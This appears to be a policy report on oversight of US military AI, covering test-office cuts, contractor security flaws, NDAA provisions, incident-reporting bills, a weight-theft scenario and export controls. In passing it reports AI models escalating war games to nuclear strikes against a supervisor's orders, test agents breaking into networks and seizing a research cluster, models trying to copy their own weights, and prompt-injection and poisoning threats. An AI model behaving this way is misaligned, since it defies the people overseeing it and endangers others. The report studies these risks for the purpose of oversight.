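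Sources disagree about the office's original size. A defence official counted 82 civilians on its staff. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts, while a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO for a figure of 126. On any of these counts, the cut to 30 civilians was a reduction of more than 60%. The office had partly recovered by January 2026, with 45 authorised posts. Its cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five, then returned to nine, but the team for land weapons fell from 19 to four and had regained only one post.

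The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the office had less capacity for oversight.

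The gap is widest for programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them, but Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 by February 2026. Some of its staff worried that the armed services might use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The test office deals with weapon systems, so the cuts matter for a drone that picks its own targets but probably not for a chatbot that drafts emails.

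Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also kills people. If a unit needs software to spot incoming drones, another year of testing could lead to more deaths than the faults it would find. An Army leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". This argument is good for a system that protects soldiers from an immediate threat, but much weaker for one that ranks people as targets, because a fault could kill the wrong person and commanders already have other methods.

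Commercial developers are also in a race, and no federal law requires an independent government office to test a chatbot before a company can sell it. Congress created such an office for weapons in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The 30-day rule also starts with a model's public release, and by then commercial users may have found some of its faults, but they are unlikely to have tried it on a list of targets.

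Military testing can stop a bad product, as it did with the Army's augmented-reality headset. Microsoft won a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop it in 2021. A year later, auditors found that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it, and in 2023 a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army did not adopt the design, and Anduril took over the project in 2025. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, so earlier testing could have saved a lot of money.

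The Pentagon's testing tradition is therefore an advantage over commercial practice, but a shrinking one. It had weaknesses even before the AI strategy. In December 2025, GAO described the role of the Pentagon's testers as "reactive" and recommended a proactive one. The evidence clearly shows that the Pentagon now gives speed more priority than it did, but not that it tests less than a commercial developer does.

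### Dangerous capabilities and fewer safeguards

Some military tasks are dangerous by design. One project in Hegseth's strategy, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is for finding new ways to fight with AI. Toh and Ayoub describe a $100 million contest, begun the same month, to build software that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. One successful entry would use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for the drones.

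These tasks are why the Pentagon wants models that refuse less, but they also make errors more serious. A model that misunderstands a sentence in an office may produce a useless email, while the same mistake in a command centre may lead to a strike on the wrong building. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. If they are right, military and commercial systems may differ more in the consequences of an error than in its probability.

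In two studies, language models played military or political decision-makers. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Most of their actions were peaceful, but a few runs ended in violence or even nuclear strikes. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour from 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. No army gives a chatbot control of nuclear weapons, and a model may behave differently in a game than in real work. The studies are still a reason to test how a model handles a crisis before it advises a commander during one.

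The premise that military programmes are riskier is less convincing if it depends on refusals being the only safeguard. A public chatbot has to refuse dangerous requests partly because its developer rarely knows who is asking. An army knows who its users are, trains them, gives them orders and can put them on trial. When a soldier asks for help planning an attack, a lawyer and a superior officer may check the plan. These controls could replace some of the refusals in a commercial model, provided someone records what each user does. They would not stop a superior officer from giving an unlawful order, or an AI agent from going beyond a lawful one.

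The strongest models also come from commercial developers, who usually run them before any army does. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear weapons, where governments led development. A new model's first chance to break into the wrong network is therefore likely to come in a company's own test, as it did at OpenAI. In this respect, military programmes may be less risky than commercial ones.

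But an army can give a weaker model more dangerous work, such as breaking into an enemy's network. The third premise is strongest for offensive operations and weakest for the office work that many of GenAI.mil's users do.

### Contractor chains

Contractors sometimes supply both a system and the evidence that it is safe. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon with technology companies, wrote guidelines for responsible AI and asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on, for example, how they evaluated performance and prevented manipulation. In a review a year later, the unit found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub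 could not tell whether anyone still followed them.

Industry also has a growing role in setting policy on acquisition, testing and oversight. In September 2025 Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became under secretary of the Army, responsible for its business operations and acquisition strategy. He has said he will stay out of most decisions that affect Anduril's financial interests. The Army Reserve commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI, and the Army says they will not work on its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub worry that industry's influence encourages shortcuts in testing. They show that companies have the access and motive to weaken tests, but do not identify a test that any of these people weakened. The Pentagon also needs advice from people who understand the technology, many of whom work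 for the companies that sell it.

Responsibility is especially hard to assign when a fault comes from how two companies' products work together. In a Navy exercise off California, drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies ran on Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy had trouble coordinating the boats and paused work for safety reasons. The two contractors' software had not worked together properly, and Anduril said it later fixed the problem. Each company could have tested its own software carefully and still missed the fault.

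The Army found more serious problems in its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters account of the memo as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

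Chiulli described three main problems:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did.
- The network ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that someone still had to assess.

Together these problems would make a leak or misuse easier to commit and harder to trace. An analyst could copy secret files without leaving a record, and an intruder who got in through one application might go unnoticed. According to ExecutiveGov, Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which connects the problems with contractors to the pressure for speed.

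Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That could be true even if the memo's counts were all correct, because Chiulli counted flaws in other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security problems. The memo concerned an early prototype, so it would be unfair to judge a finished network by it.

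The Army has since expanded the project. In June 2026 it chose Lattice as the common software for data, applications and AI models in NGC2, as part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By August NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans and reviews every application before admitting it, continues to scan it in use, and has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated.

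This is the best answer to the premise about contractors, because the Army found the faults before the network was in general use and changed how it admits software. But the evidence for the improvement comes from the Army, which showed reporters the network while seeking $4 billion for it. One successful quarantine also does not show how many suspicious applications the monitors missed.

Of the four premises, this one most clearly lacks comparative data. Civilian banks and hospitals also run software from dozens of suppliers, and the group that used Claude Mythos without permission got in through a commercial contractor. Nobody has published a comparison of how many flaws similar military and commercial systems contain, or how long their owners take to fix them. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether 200 flaws is unusual for an early prototype.

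### Clearances and isolated networks

Security clearances and isolated networks should make it harder for an outsider to steal a military model than a commercial one. They protect much less against a trusted insider such as Peter Williams. Chiulli's memo also described a network on which users could access secrets they were not cleared to see.

A military copy of a model could be better protected than the developer's and still make a leak more likely overall, because it is an extra copy to steal. Comparing the two programmes is therefore not enough to decide whether the army should have the model at all.

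### Likelihood and severity

Commercial models have far more users than military ones, so they will probably produce more misuse in total. If a public chatbot had 500 million users, each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would have to be almost 300 times as likely to misuse the model for the totals to match. That seems implausible for ordinary misuse such as fraud or harassment. But a soldier who misuses a model could do more harm, since a soldier may have access to intercepted phone calls and weapons that no customer of a public chatbot has.

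A rare failure can also matter more than a common one. Suppose that each year a commercial service has a 50% chance of an incident that costs $2 million, and a military targeting system has a 1% chance of one that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year for the commercial service and $10 million for the military system. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of deaths, but the example shows why a good safety record does not prove that a system is safe enough.

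The severity of a leak of model weights differs less between military and commercial programmes than that of other failures. A thief who copies a frontier model gets much the same abilities from a developer's data centre as from an army's, unless the military version was trained on secret information. There is also little reason to think that the army is the more likely source. The comparison is mixed for misuse, because commercial systems have more users but each military user has more power.

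The argument is most convincing for escape from control during offensive operations. An army has to turn off some ordinary safeguards and connect the agent to real targets, so the chance of an escape and the harm it could do are probably higher than in most commercial work. For drafting, translation and other office tasks, none of the four premises gives much reason to expect more escapes than in a company using the same model.

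Nobody can yet test directly whether military programmes are riskier than commercial ones, because armed forces do not publish how many AI systems they run, how often people use them or how many incidents occur. Commercial records are incomplete too, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. A fair comparison would need both sides to count the same kinds of failure in similar tasks. Auditors with security clearances could count military failures without publishing details of each incident, but only if contractors and commanders had to report incidents to them.

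## Security, testing and incident-reporting rules for contractors

US defence contractors must report cyber incidents affecting the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified information to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. This rule works for thefts and break-ins but poorly for AI agents. If a contractor's agent attacked a stranger's network, the contractor might not have to report it, because the Pentagon's own information would be safe.

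Most of the newer rules come from the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law in which Congress sets military policy. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and the 2027 act was still a bill in early December 2026.

### What CMMC protects

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect its unclassified information on their own computers. Contractors had promised for years to follow most of the same security rules, but they usually assessed their own compliance. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. A consultant it hired later put the score at minus 142. The company left the old score on file for almost a year after that, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government.

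| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information, where the most capable attackers are likely to want it | 134 | A Pentagon agency, every three years |

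The Pentagon began putting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements into new contracts in November 2025. Under its original schedule, outside assessments for Level 2 start to appear in contracts in November 2026, and Level 3 requirements follow in November 2027.

Level 2 would make several kinds of leak harder. Contractors have to control portable drives, screen staff before giving them access, limit each person's access to what their job requires, and keep logs that tie actions to named users.

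CMMC protects the Pentagon's information, not AI models as such. If a company trains a model on sensitive military images, the new weights may count as protected information. CMMC would not normally cover the weights of the general model the company started from, because they contain nothing that the Pentagon supplied. Classified networks are also outside the scheme and have their own security rules.

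### Sections 1512, 1513 and 6601

Section 1513 of the 2026 act could close much of this gap. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for every AI system it acquires, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers the system's weights, source code, training data and the software used to test it. It applies to companies that develop, store or host a system, so a cloud provider could not leave security to the developer.

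The framework must address insiders, theft, tampering and data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data. It should extend CMMC where possible. For the systems that capable attackers most want, contractors must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence, weapons and classified information. The Pentagon will have to decide how closely the protection must match, and whether it should come near the top of RAND's five security levels.

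Congress asked for a progress update on the framework by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing it or putting it into contracts. The framework will bind contractors only once the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes a similar step.

Section 1512 mainly covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had until 16 June 2026 to adopt a policy against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A good policy could stop an AI agent from following instructions that an enemy had planted in a captured document. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its security practices and the risks from AI software that staff use without permission.

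Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues for these two sections as a defence against sabotage as well as theft. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worries that an insider could poison a model's training so that it later acts against its commander's intentions. The act requires protection against tampering and insiders, but a contractor can secure a model's weights without finding out whether someone has already sabotaged them. Security checks would therefore need to include tests of the model itself.

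Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The agency knows a great deal about how states break into networks because it does so itself. Its guidance could also help developers that have no military contracts, but only if they follow it.

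### Section 1533 and the systems it misses

Military systems need testing as well as security, because good security would not have stopped a Patriot battery from mistaking a British jet for a missile. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses. The team must write a common assessment framework by 1 June 2027, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

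A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems used solely for research or testing do not count until someone deploys them. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. An agent that 40 specialists use to break into enemy networks would not count as major, although its mistakes could do far more damage than those of a chatbot on GenAI.mil, which would easily pass the threshold.

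The exemption for research is also a serious gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's tests were being tested at the time. If the armed forces ran similar tests, the agents would not have to undergo the assessment first. The Pentagon could still choose to assess small and experimental systems, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how it plans to do so.

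The assessment timetable is slow compared with the technology. Under the 30-day target in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, a model could enter service at the end of 2026 and be replaced by a newer one before its first assessment is due. On 5 June 2026, a year before the deadline for the assessment framework, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its buying procedures within 120 days so that it could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

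Congress also left the Pentagon to decide what a model must do to pass. This avoids writing a standard into law that might soon be out of date, but it means a lenient framework would satisfy the act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks the department may apply the section less cautiously than its wording suggests, because Hegseth's strategy strongly favours speed.

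According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 requires the Pentagon to give Congress a formal certification before abolishing certain teams that attack its systems to find weaknesses.

### Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has no minimum number of users. Under the version issued in January 2023, a new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice:

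- Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Before anyone uses it in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The first review can stop a bad idea before a contractor has spent much money on it. The second can take account of how the finished weapon performed in tests. The directive requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also stay within the time and area its operators intended or, if it cannot, stop or get further instructions. These requirements address the risk that a weapon will mistake a bus for a tank and hit it, although no amount of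 testing can rule this out.

One exemption from the two reviews covers systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack while an operator supervises them. Patriot would probably qualify, despite its record in 2003. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, so an agent that breaks into networks can fall outside both the reviews and section 1533.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 act now requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver. A weapon approved for a six-month emergency could remain in use for years without the Pentagon notifying Congress again.

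The directive is also easier to change than a law, because the Pentagon wrote it. Trump's order of 5 June required Hegseth to update it within 90 days and to review it every year.

### Planning for more advanced AI

Congress also required planning for AI models that do not exist yet. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), creates an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast how AI will develop, including AI that matches human abilities in general, and study how adversaries might use it. It must also propose ways to prevent misuse and assess whether commanders will still be able to override the systems they use.

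This is the only one of these sections that directly addresses loss of control, and the committee's members have enough authority to act on what they find. But they have no staff or budget of their own. They only have to meet every three months, so they might meet three or four times before their report is due. Basumallik and colleagues fear that busy members will send junior officials who can write a report but cannot settle a disagreement between the Army and the Navy. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March 2026 for a briefing on the plans, and such pressure may be needed to keep the committee active until it closes at the end of 2027.

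### Who will know if the Pentagon misses a deadline?

Most of the deadlines in these rules require the Pentagon to tell Congress something, not the public.

| Deadline | What is due | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Steering committee set up (1535) | Nobody |
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team set up (1533) | Congress, in a briefing |
| 16 June 2026 | AI security policy (1512) | Nobody |
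| 16 June 2026 | Progress update on contractor security (1513) | Congress |
| 31 August 2026 | Review of AI security practices (1512) | Congress |
| 3 September 2026 | Updated Directive 3000.09 (Trump's order) | Congress, in a briefing on any changes |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report (1535) | Congress and the public |

The Pentagon may therefore have met its deadline for the steering committee, even though there was no public sign of the committee by the end of June. The same is true of the security policy. A contractor preparing for section 1513 could wait a long time without knowing whether the framework was late or just unpublished. The steering committee's report will be a better test, since the department has to release the unclassified part.

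### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill on 2 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would make suppliers of frontier models report a long list of incidents. Four kinds would be due within 72 hours of discovery:

- Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them. This includes a model trying to copy out its own weights or break into a system that holds them. Attempts count even if they fail, as do serious weaknesses that would make a theft possible.
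- Attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information about a model, for example by recruiting an employee.
- A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud services or data used to build or run a model.
- Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of a model's data, safety filters or monitoring.

The supplier would have seven days to report other serious weaknesses, such as a back door, and worrying behaviour it had not already disclosed. Such behaviour includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised action and a marked rise in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify Congress, so lawmakers should hear about a theft within ten days of its discovery and about new behaviour within 14.

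OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how the list might work. If the research cluster its agents took over held model weights, the 72-hour rule would apply, even though this happened during a test. Counting from 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, the report would be due by 22 July. But lawyers could argue about whether the signs one of its teams saw in late May already counted as discovery. The bill requires the Pentagon to issue guidance with examples, which would have to cover cases like this.

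The duty to report also applies only to companies that develop or provide a frontier model, and the Secretary of Defense decides which models count as frontier. A cloud host that only runs someone else's model might not have to report a break-in, even if a copy of the model was stolen from its machines.

S. 4656 would also require approval before the Pentagon used AI for "high-consequence" work, including help with lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations that affect other people's networks. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and a legal review. Operators would need a clear way to switch the system off, and it would have to keep logs good enough for an investigation. A cyber agent with 40 users would need this approval, which would close one of the gaps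 in section 1533. Tests in a controlled environment would still not need approval.

Under the bill, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress 15 days before first deploying a category of such systems, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because the notice covers a category, Congress might hear about the first targeting assistant but not later ones. For most autonomous weapons, the bill would go further and require Congress to approve each system or type by name. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to profile people solely for activity the First Amendment protects, which would rule out the search of protesters' phones.

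The Senate referred Gillibrand's bill to its Armed Services Committee, which never adopted it as a whole. Eight days after she introduced it, the committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act with different provisions on military AI. Those provisions largely follow a bill from two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

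The committee kept some of the same ideas. Its version would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, require records of how a system selected its targets, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing the targets, which Gillibrand also wanted to ban. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific. S. 4656 will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

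The committee assigned the Pentagon's test office to check that these systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to test will achieve little if the office has too few people to run or check the tests.

### The incident programmes for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee draft from May 2026, takes a different approach to incidents and would create one programme for AI failures across the Pentagon. The programme borrows from safety reporting in other fields, where people are more willing to admit mistakes if their employer will not punish them for it.

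| | S. 4656 | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make suppliers disclose security problems | Learn from failures across the department |
| Who can report | Suppliers of frontier models | Troops, civilian staff and contractors at any tier |
| Deadline | 72 hours or seven days | "Prompt" |
| Near misses | Attempted thefts and some others | Yes, if serious harm was reasonably foreseeable |
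| Protection from retaliation | None specified | Yes, for reports in good faith |
| What Congress hears | A notice of each incident | Yearly totals and trends |

The House programme would be better at catching misbehaving agents because its definition of an incident includes any AI system operating outside approved safety, legal or mission limits, even if the system isn't a frontier model and does no harm. For the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that repairs were in place before anyone continued using the system. S. 4656 sets fixed deadlines and refers directly to model weights, so it would be better at alerting people to a theft.

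The two approaches could work together, but they create different incentives for admitting mistakes. A contractor with 72 hours to report and a valuable contract at stake will probably bring in its lawyers first. An engineer protected from retaliation may say more, but only if they believe the protection is real. The House draft shields a person from punishment based on the report alone, which leaves room to punish the mistake it reveals.

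Negotiators from the two chambers published a text of the 2027 act on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) did not say in its announcement whether the text included either incident programme. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still disagreed about parts of the bill. Each programme will become law only if it is in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

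The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, includes a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports. The office removed its links to those reports in July.

The 2027 act may also give contractors riskier work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its earlier version of the act described a trial in which private companies would run limited cyber operations for US Cyber Command, using their own equipment to gain and keep access to other people's networks. Government staff with security clearances would oversee them directly. If the companies used AI agents, a failure could start on a contractor's computers and spread to a foreign network. It would be hard to investigate if the contractor had no duty to report it.

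### The voluntary audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

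Independent auditors could find problems that a company's own staff have missed or prefer not to mention. They might have noticed, for example, that neither Anthropic nor its contractor Irregular had properly checked whether a test network was connected to the internet. But they will see little of the military work unless they have security clearances and the Pentagon gives them access.

The accord also leaves out much of the supply chain. Of the eight companies the Pentagon listed for its classified networks in May, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are among the six in the accord. It omits Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which host many of the systems, as well as Palantir. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may damage its reputation without necessarily breaching a contract or breaking a law.

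### An employee copies a military model

Suppose a small contractor uses sensitive but unclassified images to train a model that finds military vehicles in drone footage. One of its engineers copies the weights, about 50 megabytes, onto a portable drive and later sells them to a foreign broker.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) gives a company its best chance of stopping an employee from copying a model's weights onto a portable drive. The weights probably count as protected information, so at Level 2 the company has to control the use of portable drives. If the employee's computer blocks them, she can't copy the weights that way. But her job may be to load models onto drones that have no network connection, which requires a drive and permission to use it. The log would then show an ordinary copy by an authorised user. To catch her, someone would have to notice that no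 drone was due for an update when she made the copy.

Section 1513 could fill this gap if the Pentagon's framework required two people to be present whenever anyone copied weights. A cap on outgoing data works well for a frontier model but would be useless for a model this small. If the cap were 10 gigabytes a day, an insider could send herself the whole 50-megabyte model 200 times before reaching it.

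The testing rules would not affect the theft because they don't govern who can copy the model file. Testing under Section 1533 could establish how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, and Directive 3000.09 could keep it out of a weapon until senior officials had approved it.

S. 4656 would not help much either, because a model this small and specialised would hardly qualify as a frontier model. The older 72-hour rule for cyber incidents would probably apply, since the theft exposed the Pentagon's information. If she had worked for a frontier developer and taken its main model, S. 4656 would clearly require a report. Either way, the 72 hours begin when the company discovers the theft, and discovery can take years, as it did at Trenchant.

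The House programme would be more useful before the theft than after it. Its definition of an AI incident covers what an AI system does, so a person stealing a file does not qualify. But a colleague who noticed beforehand that anyone could walk out with a drive could probably report this as a vulnerability and be protected from retaliation. An outside auditor might notice the same weakness, but this company is not one of the six that promised to hire one.

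| Rule | Could it prevent the theft? | Could it detect the theft? | Could it punish anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Yes, if her job does not require a drive | Yes, if someone reviews the logs | The company, if it lied about its security |
| Section 1513 | Yes, if the framework requires pairs | Yes, through monitoring | The company, through its contract |
| Section 1533 and Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No |
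| S. 4656 | No | No, but it could spread the warning about a stolen frontier model | The company, through its contract |
| House incident programme | Yes, if a colleague reports the weakness | Unlikely | No |
| Voluntary audits | Not at this company | Not at this company | No |
| Criminal law | Only by deterring her | No | The engineer |

Criminal prosecution would come last. The engineer could go to prison for up to ten years for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if she meant to benefit a foreign government. A long sentence might deter other engineers, but the broker would still have the model. The company would improve its security more by paying for a second person in the room than by paying for faster reporting of the loss.

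### Do the rules favour large firms?

The main objection to security rules is that small companies can least afford them. When the Pentagon issued the CMMC rules, it estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Each year, that comes to 3.5% of revenue for a company with $1 million in annual revenue and about 0.004% for one with $1 billion. The estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, because the Pentagon assumed contractors already had them in place.

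If small firms give up defence work, the Pentagon will depend even more on a few large suppliers, which is the problem it says it had with Anthropic. A start-up that waits months for an assessor may also run out of money, and soldiers may have to wait for software that could protect them. Congress took this argument seriously enough to require the Pentagon, under section 1513, to count delay as a drawback.

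Trenchant's estimated loss of $35 million from a single theft would pay for about 330 of those small-firm assessments. If certification prevented one such theft among every 330 small firms over three years, the assessments would be worth their cost. But the estimate of Trenchant's losses is uncertain, and most small contractors hold nothing nearly as valuable. The argument therefore supports strict rules for companies that hold model weights or exploits, and much lighter ones for companies that write travel-booking software.

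Section 1513's requirements must already be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. In its draft of the 2027 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed grants to help small businesses pay for Level 2 certification. Grants would address the complaint about unfairness better than exemptions, because thieves would target exempt companies first.

The complaint about delay is weaker for reporting rules than for testing. A contractor can keep working while it writes an incident report, and even the 15 days' notice in S. 4656 allows for emergencies. Realistic testing takes time, but that delay is easier to justify for a system that recommends people as targets than for one that drafts emails. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to put robust safeguards for military AI into the 2027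 act.

Small firms could also avoid some of the cost by not holding weights. They could build their software on a certified host's computers and send requests to a model that stays there. This would leave fewer copies to steal. It would also bring more business to Amazon, Microsoft and the other large hosts, and make a break-in at any one of them more serious.

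## Export controls and international rules

A contractor can follow every domestic security rule and still sell a model to a foreign buyer who passes it on to someone else. Governments try to prevent this with export controls, which require a seller to get a licence before sending certain products to certain places or people.

### How a licence works

In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences for dual-use goods, software and technology. Suppose a company in Virginia wants to sell a firm in Malaysia a program that tests networks by breaking into them:

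1. The company looks for the program on a control list, which describes items by what they can do.
2. It checks whether this kind of item needs a licence for Malaysia. The answer may be different for Canada or Russia.
3. It checks the end user, meaning whoever will actually use the program. If the Malaysian firm works for Chinese military intelligence, the sale may need a licence even if the program is not on the list.
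4. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies for one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. Officials can refuse, or attach conditions such as a ban on resale.

Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in its American office is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The company may need a licence to let an Indian engineer in Virginia read a controlled program's source code, but not to let her run the finished program. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the US.

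Export controls generally do not cover anything its owner has published for everyone to download, so Meta needed no licence to release Llama. Chinese military researchers later used Llama to build ChatBIT.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

BIS first brought AI models under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its "AI diffusion" rule mainly covered advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights and made exceptions for companies from 18 close allies.

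The rule covered the export of model weights but not remote use of the models from abroad. A developer would have needed permission to put a copy of its best model in a data centre in Brazil, but a customer in Brazil could still have sent questions to the copy in Virginia.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department stopped enforcing it, and for the next year no export restrictions applied specifically to frontier models.

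### The order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these private letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. It had often sent them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

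This letter went much further. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner anywhere access to either model. That included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The government was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write exploits. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon had raised the problem and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and other models had them too. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

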